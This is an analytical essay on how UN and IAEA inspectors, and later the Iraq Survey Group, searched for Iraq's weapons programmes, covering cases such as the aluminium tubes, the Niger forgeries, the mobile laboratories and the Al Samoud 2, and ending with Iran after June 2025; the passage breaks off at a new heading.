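The agency's second inspection team found the separation equipment in military camps. While guards held the inspectors at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq sent a longer declaration on 7 July but still denied that it had worked on a weapon.

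In September and October 1991 inspectors seized many documents about the programme. Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed everything on weapon design. But the inspectors had secured enough papers to prove that Al Atheer, which Iraq called a centre for producing materials, existed to develop and build nuclear weapons. Iraq admitted on 21 October that the site had also served the weapons programme.

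Information about Iraq's suppliers gave inspectors another check. After talks in 1993, Iraq began to disclose the networks it had used to buy equipment. From October 1996, the IAEA and UNSCOM received notice of planned exports to Iraq that included items on their monitoring lists. By October 1998 they had received about 190 notices, seven of them for items on the nuclear list.

The IAEA removed or destroyed what it found:

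- Between November 1991 and February 1994 it shipped all the known weapon-usable material, mostly research reactor fuel, out of Iraq in five consignments.
- It blew up more than 50,000 square metres of factory and laboratory space.
- It destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys.

The agency combined the documents, equipment and declarations into what it called a "technically coherent picture". A country that makes its own bomb material has to mine or import uranium, convert it, enrich it and build a device, and each stage needs material from the one before. Inspectors could therefore check whether the known plants and quantities fitted together. A gap between two stages would have pointed to an undiscovered plant, but a second, complete set of plants would have left no gap. The IAEA acknowledged that the possibility of duplicate facilities made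 its picture uncertain.

### Why nuclear work leaves more to check

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams. To make the rest, Iraq would have needed large plants with specialised equipment and a supply of uranium that inspectors could weigh and seal. Anthrax was harder to rule out because, unlike uranium, it could be regrown from a small vial, and Iraq had poured away the bulk agent without records.

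Even this material balance was not exact. Uranium had stuck in the equipment at the Al Jesira plants, and the agency had to estimate how much. In 2003, after Iraq supplied more information, it revised the estimate, which reduced the amount unaccounted for. The discrepancy did not imply a hidden weapon, because this uranium was not enriched.

The IAEA could also test its own sampling. It regularly collected water, sediment and living matter from Iraq's main rivers and lakes. The samples showed no sign of prohibited work but did contain radioactive substances that Iraqi hospitals were using legally, so the inspectors knew that the method could detect small releases of radioactivity. UNSCOM had no comparable check on its first samples from Al Hakam, which had shown no trace of anthrax. Helicopters with radiation detectors also flew over former nuclear sites in 1994, 1997 and 1998, and the last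 two surveys showed no significant differences at the sites covered in both.

Neither method would necessarily have detected a few scientists running computer simulations, or a box of centrifuge parts. The agency also warned that Iraq might buy bomb material abroad. Iraq would then not need the large plants that made a secret programme easier to find, and the inspectors would have to rely heavily on controls in other countries. On these points, the nuclear file was not much easier to close than the others.

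### What the IAEA stated in 1998 and 1999

By 1998 the IAEA had judged that further investigation of the old programme was bringing diminishing returns, and it moved most of its resources to monitoring. Some members of the Council wanted to close the nuclear file, but Britain and the United States objected. On 29 July the Council rejected a Russian proposal to end the investigation, according to the Arms Control Association. ElBaradei denied that the agency was about to clear Iraq.

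The remaining questions were about the past. In 1997 the IAEA asked Iraq to clarify five matters, and Iraq replied, without giving a reason, that they needed no clarification, according to a letter published by the UN Security Council (1997). UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) forwarded a report to the Council listing what the agency still wanted. It sought documents on Iraq's progress in weapon design and centrifuges, the identity of a foreigner who had allegedly offered to help, and concrete evidence of when and how Iraq had abandoned the programme.

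Iraq said it had no more documents about abandoning the programme, and the IAEA had no evidence to confirm or refute this. UNSCOM was in much the same position with the anthrax, but it could not account for possible weapons, whereas the IAEA mainly did not know how far Iraqi scientists had got. The agency therefore based its monitoring plan on the worst case, that Iraq could design a bomb, and looked for any sign that it was obtaining the material for one. Answers to the old questions would have reduced the uncertainty, but the plan could work without them.

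The IAEA's formal statements always came with a reservation.

| Date of statement | What the IAEA found | Its reservation |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | "No indications" that Iraq could still make weapon-usable material in amounts of practical significance | It could not give "absolute assurance of the absence of readily concealable items" |
| October 1998 | Only a "few remaining questions and concerns" | Judging Iraq's compliance remained the Council's prerogative |
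| February 1999 | The same finding on Iraq's capability | A lack of indications did not mean that no prohibited items existed |
| March 2003, on the position in December 1998 | "No unresolved disarmament issues in the nuclear area" | Questions remained about the past programme |

The August 1998 wording comes from the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), and the February 1999 wording from a report published by the UN Security Council (1999). The clearest phrase, "no unresolved disarmament issues", comes from two reports the agency wrote in March and April 2003, looking back. The agency had been more guarded in 1998, writing that July that it was prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents, samples of important components and possibly some unenriched uranium.

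Critics still thought the agency was too confident. In May 1998 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group, raised questions about missing weapon components, uranium stocks and centrifuge research, which FAS listed as unresolved. FAS also warned that, in some scenarios, Iraq might build a bomb before anyone detected it, since it lacked only the fissile material.

### Four years without inspectors

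The IAEA's confidence depended on its staff staying in the country. In the autumn of 1997, a dispute over American inspectors stopped the agency's work for 23 days. When its staff returned, they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days. They found that Iraq had declared every movement of equipment and put everything back. The agency judged it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had done prohibited work in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

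The inspectors' absence began in December 1998 and lasted almost four years, long enough for Iraq to build something new. The IAEA studied satellite images but considered them no substitute for inspections. When it returned in November 2002, it regarded the possible revival of the nuclear programme as the only open disarmament question, according to its work programme (IAEA 2003).

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes a search in which teams averaging 14 people carried out 237 inspections in less than four months. They visited about 148 places, 27 of them new to the agency, and entered more than 1,600 buildings, including private homes and presidential compounds. Iraq did not delay them. Vehicles with radiation detectors drove about 8,000 kilometres. Customs investigators and computer specialists copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of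 data from trading companies and factory purchasing departments, and were still analysing it when the war began.

Interviews went less well. Scientists at first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to speak alone if they could tape the conversation. Only two of the 17 people the IAEA chose to interview talked in private without a tape.

The inspectors accounted for every important machine tool they had tagged before 1998. Iraq's industry had declined badly. Fewer than a third of the people who had worked on centrifuges were still at the company that succeeded their old group.

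In 1998 Iraq had 228 tonnes of HMX under IAEA seal. HMX is a high explosive that can be used to set off a nuclear bomb. Iraq later said it had moved 32 tonnes, mostly for civilian use. Inspectors resealed the remaining 196 tonnes, followed the paperwork for the 32 tonnes and found traces of HMX at the declared sites. But they had no technical way to measure how much Iraq had used up in explosions, a problem similar to the one with the poured-out anthrax.

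The IAEA reported that, by the time the UN ordered its staff out on 17 March 2003, they had seen "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". It added that it had not finished its investigation and that even the assurance it hoped to give later would have "a degree of uncertainty". "Plausible" allowed for the indications that other governments had put forward. The agency had examined two of these, the aluminium tubes and the alleged uranium deal with Niger, and found neither convincing.

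### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In September 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney, apparently referring to the tubes, said Americans knew "with absolute certainty" that Saddam was acquiring the equipment he needed to enrich uranium. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted the CIA's view, although Department of Energy experts thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and the State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed with the CIA. Powell still presented the claim to the Council in February 2003.

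Iraq said it wanted the aluminium tubes for an unguided rocket it was copying. The IAEA checked this by visiting the sites and studying documents. It also looked for the other things a centrifuge programme would need. Iraq had declared magnets of twelve designs, and centrifuge experts inspected the places that used them, read the engineering drawings and analysed samples. None of the magnets could have gone directly into a centrifuge bearing, and Iraq could not make suitable ones. Its machines also produced poor tubes from its own stock of aluminium, so it was less likely to be able to make good ones itself.

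The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq meant the tubes for anything but rockets. In their work programme they called centrifuge use "unlikely", although others had asserted it with complete certainty. They were still making inquiries with foreign magnet manufacturers. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the tubes were most likely for conventional rockets.

The tubes alone could not have settled the question because they suited both centrifuges and rockets, which made them weak evidence for either. The evidence against a centrifuge programme came mostly from the absence of the magnets, plants and staff that it would have needed and a rocket programme would not.

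### The uranium from Niger

The other claim was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001. In early October 2002, the US embassy in Rome received papers that appeared to prove the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau suspected at once that they were fakes and on 16 October passed copies to the CIA, where an official filed them in a vault. The CIA had the claim taken out of a speech by President George W. Bush that month, but a version of it appeared in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

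The IAEA received the documents on 4 February 2003. It analysed them and within weeks reported that they were forgeries and that the allegation based on them was unfounded. Outside experts agreed with its conclusion. The IAEA had repeatedly asked governments for specific information it could act on, but received little until near the end of the inspections. Because of the delay, the claim circulated for months among people who had not tested it.

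Exposing the forgery removed one reason to suspect that Iraq had tried to import uranium, but the agency told the Council that it could not conclude Iraq had never tried, and that it would keep looking. Even if Iraq had bought uranium, it would still have needed to convert and enrich it to make a bomb, and the inspectors had found no working plant for either.

### Why American officials discounted the IAEA

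On 16 March 2003, the day before the UN ordered the inspectors out, Cheney said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam was doing.

The failure before 1991 was a good reason to distrust inspections limited to declared material, but a much weaker reason to distrust inspectors who could enter any building and had just searched more than 1,600 of them. It was also no reason to trust American intelligence over the inspectors, since American intelligence had missed most of the same programme.

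The CIA's reports to Congress relied on Iraq's past behaviour and on gaps in what outsiders could observe. In 1998 the agency wrote that Iraq was still hiding documents and probably some equipment. In 1999 it acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of renewed weapons work since the inspectors left, but said that such work "must be regarded as likely" given Iraq's past. In February 2002 its director, George Tenet, told the Senate that Saddam "never abandoned his nuclear weapons program". He pointed to scientists, documents and equipment that could support a revival. Iraq did have many of these, as the IAEA's monitoring plan had assumed.

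*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a historian's chapter, argues that the CIA concentrated on the small unknown part of the nuclear programme and lost sight of its successful dismantling. The historian traces this to politics under Bill Clinton as well as Bush. American military planners had used Iraq as their model of a "rogue state" after the Cold War, and from the mid-1990s the US government wanted Saddam gone. The historian argues that analysts therefore never seriously considered that disarmament might have worked, but offers this as a hypothesis because many intelligence records are still secret and the evidence comes largely from public reports.

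The argument is strongest for the years after 1998. It is less convincing for the early 1990s, because the chapter dates the dismantling to 1992, when Iraq was still concealing much of its centrifuge work. Suspicion was reasonable until at least 1995. The CIA was also right that Iraq was hiding papers, but it was wrong to treat hidden remains of an old programme as evidence of a new one. In early 2003 inspectors found many documents on enriching uranium with lasers in a former scientist's home, but all the work they described dated from before 1991.

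The CIA sent questions to thirty of the scientists through their relatives in the United States, and all thirty replied that the programmes had ended long ago. According to the chapter, which relies here on the journalist James Risen, the CIA suggested that they were lying and did not pass their answers to senior policymakers. The scientists had reasons to lie, as UNMOVIC's witnesses did. But if the CIA was going to dismiss every denial, their answers could not have persuaded it that Iraq had stopped.

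## Two searches that found no stockpiles, 2002–2005

Between November 2002 and the end of 2004, UNMOVIC and the Iraq Survey Group each searched Iraq for prohibited weapons, and neither found a stockpile. UNMOVIC's search did not persuade the American and British governments that there were no stockpiles, but the Iraq Survey Group's did, although its teams had not looked everywhere either and left some of their own questions open.

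### Starting without leads

UNMOVIC's hardest task was to "verify the absence" of anything prohibited from the four years without inspectors. Iraq declared no stocks or factories from that period, so the inspectors had no starting point. Four years could have been enough to build new weapons plants. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq had taken about three years to build most of its main chemical weapons plant, at Al Muthanna, and begin large-scale production there. It had needed only two to build Al Hakam and make more than 27,000 litres of biological agent.

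Iraq's declaration of 7 December 2002 was more than 12,000 pages long but gave the inspectors little help. UNMOVIC found that the biological weapons section was essentially a reorganised version of one from 1997, and that the chemical and missile sections drew heavily on declarations from 1996. Most of the new information concerned work that Iraq described as legal.

Inspections resumed on 27 November. Two months later, Blix (2003) reported in *An Update on Inspection* that UNMOVIC had 260 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, about 100 of them inspectors. Teams arrived without notice and almost always got in promptly, including at presidential sites and private homes. UNMOVIC never saw convincing evidence that Iraq had known they were coming. Inspectors used eight helicopters for transport and to watch traffic around large sites, so that nobody could drive anything away unseen. Iraq at first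 attached conditions to flights by American U-2 surveillance aircraft, then dropped them, and the first U-2 flew for UNMOVIC on 17 February.

| Position at | Inspections | Sites | Sites never inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | About 300 | More than 230 | More than 20 |
| 28 February 2003 | More than 550 | About 350 | 44 |
| End of inspections, March 2003 | 731 | 411 | 88 |

The Arms Control Association's final figures work out at between six and seven inspections a day, but 323 of the 411 sites were already known to inspectors. At those sites the teams had to establish what each building was now used for, find the equipment that UNSCOM had tagged, and take samples. This work was necessary because Iraq could have restarted an old plant, but it was less likely to uncover a new plant elsewhere. The number of new sites doubled in the last two and a half weeks, so the search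 was only beginning to move beyond known sites when it stopped.

By the end of February the teams had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples. They had screened three-quarters of them in UNMOVIC's Baghdad laboratory, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq's civilian chemical and biological industries had grown only modestly since 1998.

The inspectors had much less success with people. They asked 54 Iraqis for private interviews and held 14. Iraq named about 400 people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes and later added about 80, but UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500. Iraq also left suppliers out of its declarations. In almost 500 cases in the missile field, it had not properly identified who sold it an import, and it often gave the source as the "local market" when the item had plainly come from abroad.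 These omissions did not point to any particular weapon, but they kept inspectors from tracing weapons through the people and suppliers Iraq had left out.

About a dozen governments gave UNMOVIC intelligence. One tip led to the scientist's home that held the papers on laser enrichment, and others led to sites with nothing prohibited. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, argued that the fruitless visits were also useful because they showed that the suspected items were not at those sites. At some of them inspectors found ordinary munitions, so a convoy leaving a depot was not necessarily moving chemical weapons. Powell had told the Council that Iraq was clearing a munitions depot before an inspection, because American analysts had identified trucks there as chemical decontamination vehicles. Blix noted that the two satellite images of the depot had been taken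 several weeks apart, and that the movement between them could just as easily have been routine.

### The mobile laboratories

Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in trucks. The reports usually described three articulated trucks that together formed a small factory. One carried fermenters, another carried tanks for mixing and preparation, and the third had equipment to process and store the product. Iraq reportedly had several such sets and used them from 1998 to 2002, perhaps longer.

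The idea had some basis. Iraq had admitted that it seriously considered mobile plants in the late 1980s, but said that it had rejected them as impractical. UNMOVIC also found the reports reasonably consistent with one another. That consistency would be weak evidence if the reports shared an origin, which UNMOVIC could not rule out because it had no direct access to the people who had supplied them.

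Inspectors looked for places where such trucks could have connected to water, power or other services. They visited declared and undeclared sites and saw mobile laboratories for testing food, mobile workshops, and large containers with seed-processing equipment. They found nothing prohibited. Iraq denied having any mobile plants and handed over photographs of legitimate vehicles that it suggested might have led to the story.

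The question stayed open because mobile laboratories were, as UNMOVIC had warned, the hardest targets to find. A truck may be somewhere else on the day inspectors visit, so they cannot rule it out by searching a site, as they can with a building. UNMOVIC planned to check roads and railways with movable checkpoints, helicopters, drones and random searches of freight trains, but it left Iraq before setting up this system.

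The main source for the story was an Iraqi defector with the American code name Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and talked to German intelligence officers. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq by the commission that President Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The commission and a Senate committee both traced Powell's claim that Iraq had stocks of biological weapons, and the means to make more, to CIA information that came mainly from Curveball, and only indirectly, according to a comparison of their findings by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

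After the invasion, investigators established that Curveball had not been in Iraq at some of the times when he claimed to have worked on the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Officials had doubted him before the war, but the Bush administration used his claims without a caveat. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made up the mobile laboratories, as Democracy Now!'s *Key Bush Admin "Source" Admits to Lying about Iraqi WMD* (2011) reported. His absence from Iraq is better evidence than this confession, which proves little by itself because he is an admitted liar.

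A second piece of evidence for mobile laboratories appeared after the invasion, when coalition forces captured two trailers. In May 2003 the CIA announced that they were plants for making biological agents. Blix told the Council in June that the information and photographs Iraq had given UNMOVIC did not match the American description, and that he could not evaluate the trailers from published material. The Iraq Survey Group then examined them and judged that they were almost certainly built only to produce hydrogen.

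Inspectors could not have learned any of this by inspecting sites in Iraq in early 2003. The most direct way to test the claim was to question the man who had made it, but UNMOVIC did not have access to him.

### Underground sites and drones

Reports described underground factories and stores in places from the northern mountains to a hospital in Baghdad. The searches already described covered the locations that inspectors could identify and found no such site. Many reports gave no usable location, and for these UNMOVIC could only ask for more information.

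UNMOVIC concluded only that the visits were evidence against the particular reports it had checked. Inspectors had seen few of the vast number of places in Iraq where someone could have hidden a store. On 7 March Blix said that this work and the road checks would require more staff, though not twice as many. He said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

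Inspectors could examine Iraq's drones, but they disagreed with Iraq's critics about what the drones were for. Iraq was not allowed any unmanned aircraft with a range above 150 kilometres or any designed to carry chemical or biological agents. Governments reported that it had built some that flew further, and one report gave a range of 500 kilometres. Even a drone that could carry only a few tens of kilograms would be dangerous if it carried anthrax. Iraq had considered spraying biological agents from remotely piloted aircraft in 1988, and in 1990 it had adapted a MiG fighter to fly without a pilot, possibly for the same purpose.

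Iraq declared two new remotely piloted models, each with a range of 100 kilometres. Inspectors then found another drone, with a 7.45-metre wingspan, that Iraq had not declared. MEED's *US criticise handling of banned Iraqi drone find* (2003) reported that they found it on 4 March, during an unannounced visit to a flight-test centre at Samarra, and that American officials criticised Blix for leaving it out of his speech three days later. UNMOVIC had not decided whether the drone was banned, despite the headline, because it had yet to establish how far the drone could fly and what it could carry. UNMOVIC mentioned the find in its written working document and asked Iraq for records of imported engines, airframes and guidance equipment.

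Iraq sent extensive information about the drones on 19 March, the day the invasion began, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). By then the inspectors had left. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had intended the drones it was developing at the time of the invasion for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. Unlike the mobile laboratories case, this one might have been settled by a few more weeks of measurements and paperwork.

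### The Al Samoud 2

UNMOVIC's most important find was the Al Samoud 2, a liquid-fuelled missile that Iraq had declared and had built largely with engines from anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq's own test data showed that one had flown 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. A second type, the solid-fuelled Al Fatah, had reached 161 kilometres.

Iraqi officials said the finished versions would stay within the range limit. Their case was weak even before anyone calculated the range. In 1994 UNSCOM had ordered Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 millimetres, and the Al Samoud 2 measured 760. In 1997 UNSCOM had forbidden Iraq to use certain anti-aircraft engines in ballistic missiles. Iraq then imported about 380 engines in breach of the arms embargo, and some shipments for its missile work arrived as late as December 2002.

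UNMOVIC gathered missile experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States on 10 and 11 February. They concluded unanimously that both declared versions of the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than 150 kilometres, but asked for more data on the Al Fatah. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the Al Samoud 2 and two chambers for casting large solid-fuel motors, which Iraq had rebuilt after UNSCOM wrecked them. Destruction started on 1 March. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks" (*Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles by then.

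Iraq had not finished destroying the missiles when the inspectors left. Blix (2003) reported in June, in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it had declared as deployed. The Arms Control Association gives 72 destroyed and 25 left, probably because its total includes missiles the army had not yet received. Half the warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact.

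The figures for the engines did not agree. The association said that inspectors found 231 engines beyond the 131 Iraq had declared. UNMOVIC put imports at 380 but listed only five engines as destroyed and 326 as still to be destroyed, and did not explain the difference. In February it put the amount of a mustard gas ingredient it had found and destroyed at one litre, and in May at half a litre. Inspectors had handled these items within the previous few months and had every reason to count them carefully. Nobody suspected UNMOVIC of hiding engines, but similar discrepancies in Iraq's accounts for 1991, which were much larger and older, had counted as unresolved disarmament issues.

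The other finds were small. The teams found the empty rocket warheads already described, part of a small bomb designed to scatter chemical or biological agents, and fuel tanks that Iraq had modified for possible use as sprayers. They also confirmed Iraq's statement that it had repaired and reinstalled eight pieces of chemical equipment that UNSCOM had put out of use.

The Al Samoud 2 case showed that inspectors could establish a violation and have the weapons destroyed while Iraq's government was still in power. It was weaker evidence that they could find hidden weapons, because Iraq had supplied the data. Blix pointed out in June that the same was true of the 1990s. Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that UNSCOM destroyed, or the sites where inspectors found them, and most were destroyed by 1994. UNSCOM had exposed the hidden biological programme but found only remnants of its weapons.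 Blix said that neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made a significant find of weapons for many years, which could mean that Iraq had destroyed them or concealed them well.

### Blix's three briefings

Blix's reports to the Council changed over six weeks, mainly in how he judged Iraq's conduct. On 27 January he separated cooperation on "process", such as opening sites, from cooperation on "substance", meaning handing over weapons or evidence that they were gone. He said Iraq was doing fairly well on process, but that "it is not enough to open doors". On substance, he said Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today", and contrasted it with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons.

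Iraq's representatives argued that without evidence against them they should be presumed innocent. Blix replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had prohibited weapons nor that it had none, and added that "presumptions do not solve the problem." He took the same approach to the empty rocket warheads, giving the Council two possible explanations without choosing between them. Iraq might have overlooked the warheads since 1991, as it said, or they might be part of a larger hidden stock, because several thousand chemical rockets were unaccounted for.

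Blix gave a more favourable report on 14 February 2003. He said UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq had provided papers and names and set up a commission to search for documents. These steps might indicate a more active attitude, he said, though they had resolved no open issue. He acknowledged that many intelligence agencies were convinced the weapons existed and that governments had sources he lacked. But inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly, so he could neither endorse the governments' belief nor, without access to their sources, refute it.

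By 7 March 2003, Blix saw that Iraqi initiatives had accelerated since the end of January. He welcomed them but said their value depended on how many questions they settled, and that steps taken three or four months after Resolution 1441 could not count as the "immediate" cooperation it demanded. He reported no evidence of mobile or underground plants. He said the key remaining tasks "would not take years, nor weeks, but months."

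Blix's estimate assumed that Iraq would keep cooperating actively and that foreign governments would keep up the pressure, which at the time meant armies on Iraq's borders. It covered the key disarmament tasks, which the Council had not yet approved. It did not cover monitoring to make sure that Iraq did not start again, which would continue for as long as the Council wished. Even with these conditions, the estimate was probably too optimistic. In three and a half months of inspections, UNMOVIC did not shorten the list of unresolved issues, and resolving some of them, such as the anthrax, depended on facts that Iraqi scientists were hiding from their own government.

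After the invasion, Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes, apart from the missile. He repeated that it was wrong to "jump to the conclusion that something exists just because it is unaccounted for". In *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC judged the task more harshly than Blix had in 2003: "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." It still considered inspections largely successful, mainly because they had deterred Iraq, and believed that Iraq had done prohibited missile work after the early 1990s only while the inspectors were away.

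### The Iraq Survey Group

The Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,400 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, took over the search from military units in the summer of 2003. Its leader, David Kay, had directed nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991. He resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, succeeded him. UNMOVIC offered to return to Iraq to check the results, but had to follow the search through the press. By the end of May 2003 the coalition had not asked it for information or help.

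The group had powers that UN inspectors had lacked. No Iraqi government could block its access to sites. It held many of the regime's senior officials, including Saddam from December 2003, and could question them for months and compare their answers with captured government files. But it worked during a growing insurgency, at sites that Iraqis had looted or that officials had cleared before the war.

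Duelfer, special advisor to the director of central intelligence (DCI), issued the main report on 30 September 2004 (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). On chemical weapons, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and found no credible indications that it had made chemical munitions since. It attributed this restraint to Iraq's wish to end sanctions, or to fear of attack if anyone discovered new weapons. Its findings on the biological, nuclear and missile programmes, described in earlier sections, were similar, and it found no stockpile of any kind.

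The group explained that Iraq had too many conventional munitions to examine them all, so its teams searched for chemical weapons in the places most likely to have held them. They concentrated on 11 major depots that intelligence agencies had linked to chemical weapons before the war. At the most suspicious, Musayyib, an extensive investigation found no chemical weapons activity. The group also found other plausible explanations for the movements at the depots that analysts had taken as signs of hidden weapons. An annex reviews 24 ammunition supply points, but Kay had told Congress in October 2003 that Iraq had about 130, some covering more than 50 square miles. The group's confidence therefore cannot have come mainly from searching every bunker.

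Much of the evidence that Iraq had no stockpiles came from what Iraqis did during the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group had reports that Saddam's son Uday, who commanded a militia, tried to obtain chemical weapons to use against the invaders. It found no evidence that Iraq obtained any at that time, and no credible evidence that any unit in the field knew of plans to use them. That Iraq used no chemical weapons would prove little by itself, since it had plenty in 1991 and did not use them against the coalition. Uday's apparent failure to get any while the regime was fighting to survive is stronger evidence.

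The group judged that Saddam had never abandoned his intention to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard within three to six months. One of its former experts estimated that nerve agents would take two years, if Iraq could import the ingredients. From 1991 to 2003, Iraq's intelligence service also ran secret laboratories, never declared to the UN, to test poisons, partly on people. Teams found no sign of chemical weapons work there, but many of the sites had been emptied or looted, and the officials they questioned revealed very little. Parts found at a few depots suggested that Iraq might have built experimental chemical rounds, but the group could not tell when or why.

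### Syria and the old shells

In March 2005 Duelfer added several addenda to the report. He wrote that after more than 18 months the group had taken its investigation as far as feasible, and that there was little more to learn from the detainees. One addendum addressed the suspicion that Iraq had sent its weapons to Syria before the war. The group judged an official transfer unlikely, and none of the Iraqis it had questioned who were in a position to know admitted to direct knowledge of one. But worsening security had cut the inquiry short, and the group could not rule out the unofficial movement of limited materials.

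Searching Iraq could not rule out the theory that its weapons had been moved to Syria, because the theory was meant to explain why none were found in Iraq. Testing it required evidence about the border, about Syria, or from the people who would have organised the convoys. The Iraq Survey Group could obtain only the last of these, and what it heard counted against the theory. Evidence that Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 also counts against it, since Iraq could not have exported weapons in 2003 that it no longer had.

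The old munitions posed a greater challenge to the finding, because they were chemical weapons inside Iraq. The group had recovered 53 by September 2004. In June 2006 American officials released a summary of a military intelligence report that put the number found since 2003 at about 500. In 2014 C. J. Chivers of *The New York Times* reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that the military had kept most of the finds secret. Troops unearthed more than 2,400 rockets in 2006 at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad. UNMOVIC had found two empty chemical warheads at the Taji munitions stores in early 2003.

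Iraq had made all 5,000 during or just after its war with Iran, and none came from a programme run after 1991. Many were corroded, leaking or empty, but some still held enough agent to injure the soldiers who handled them. Duelfer's addenda had predicted further finds. During the war with Iran the army had sent tens of thousands of chemical munitions to front lines that kept moving, and had lost or abandoned some of them. Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions in all, so 5,000 leftovers would be fewer than one for every twenty used.

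The finds do not contradict the conclusion that Iraq had no stockpile, if that means weapons the government knew about and could have used. They contradict the broader claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons left, and anyone who had certified that in 2003 or 2004 would have been wrong by thousands of items. They also fit UNMOVIC's suspicion that Iraq had no complete inventory of such weapons, and they show how much two searches could miss. If soldiers occupying the country needed years to come across thousands of rockets and shells, a small, carefully hidden store could have escaped everyone.

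### Why people believed the second result

On 7 October 2004, the day after the CIA published the report, President Bush acknowledged that Iraq had not had the weapons his intelligence agencies had believed were there, a conclusion he had not drawn from UNMOVIC's results. The two searches differed in several ways, so the reason is hard to isolate, but some differences mattered more than others.

Access to sites was probably the least important difference between the two searches. In its few months, UNMOVIC entered almost every site it chose, promptly and without warning. The Survey Group had much longer but left many munitions unexamined. But it had far better access to people and documents. UNMOVIC held 14 private interviews with witnesses still living under Saddam, and Blix said afterwards that the regime had cast doubt on the credibility of all UNMOVIC's interviews.

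Iraqi denials became better evidence after the regime fell. Under Saddam, as with the anthrax, they had given the inspectors almost no information. Afterwards, anyone who could lead the Americans to a stockpile had much to gain, perhaps including release from prison, and Saddam could no longer punish him. Yet nobody led them to one. Some witnesses did have new reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of prosecution or of insurgents. But Taha and her colleagues admitted the dumping at Radwaniyah, which they had hidden for twelve years, so at least some people were revealing embarrassing secrets. This is the best reason to think that the second search's result was better founded as well as more widely believed.

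The governments that ran the Survey Group had gone to war over the weapons and would have gained greatly from finding them. When their own investigators reported that there were none, few people could suspect them of not having tried. The trailers are the clearest example, since the group rejected a discovery that the CIA had already announced. American officials had suspected Blix of not wanting to find weapons. The governments' interest in finding them gave outsiders a reason to believe that the group tried hard and reported honestly, but its chance of finding a hidden item still depended on its witnesses, its documents and the sites it visited.

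The stakes had also fallen. In March 2003 a mistaken assurance might have left a hostile government with anthrax. By 2005 that government was gone, and any leftover weapons would have endangered troops and civilians but would not have been a threat from a state. The Syrian question was still unresolved in 2005, much as the mobile laboratories had been in 2003, but it did not lead to military action. This made it easier for governments to accept doubts they would have found intolerable two years earlier, though the lower stakes did not make it more likely that the weapons were gone.

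The searchers' interest in the result and the lower stakes probably mattered more to the American government than the quality of the evidence. UNMOVIC could not have offered either, because it worked for the UN and had to report while the decision on war was still open.

### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA faced a similar interruption in Iran. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left the country. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June, when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to check this material for five months and had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that inspectors use to track declared material.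 Its staff had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants. The agency had verified most of the uranium before the attacks, so it knew roughly how much there had been, whereas UNMOVIC had never established how much anthrax there had been in Iraq. But the agency could not tell whether the uranium lay buried under the damaged sites or whether Iran had moved some of it.

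## How governments reasoned from a search that found nothing

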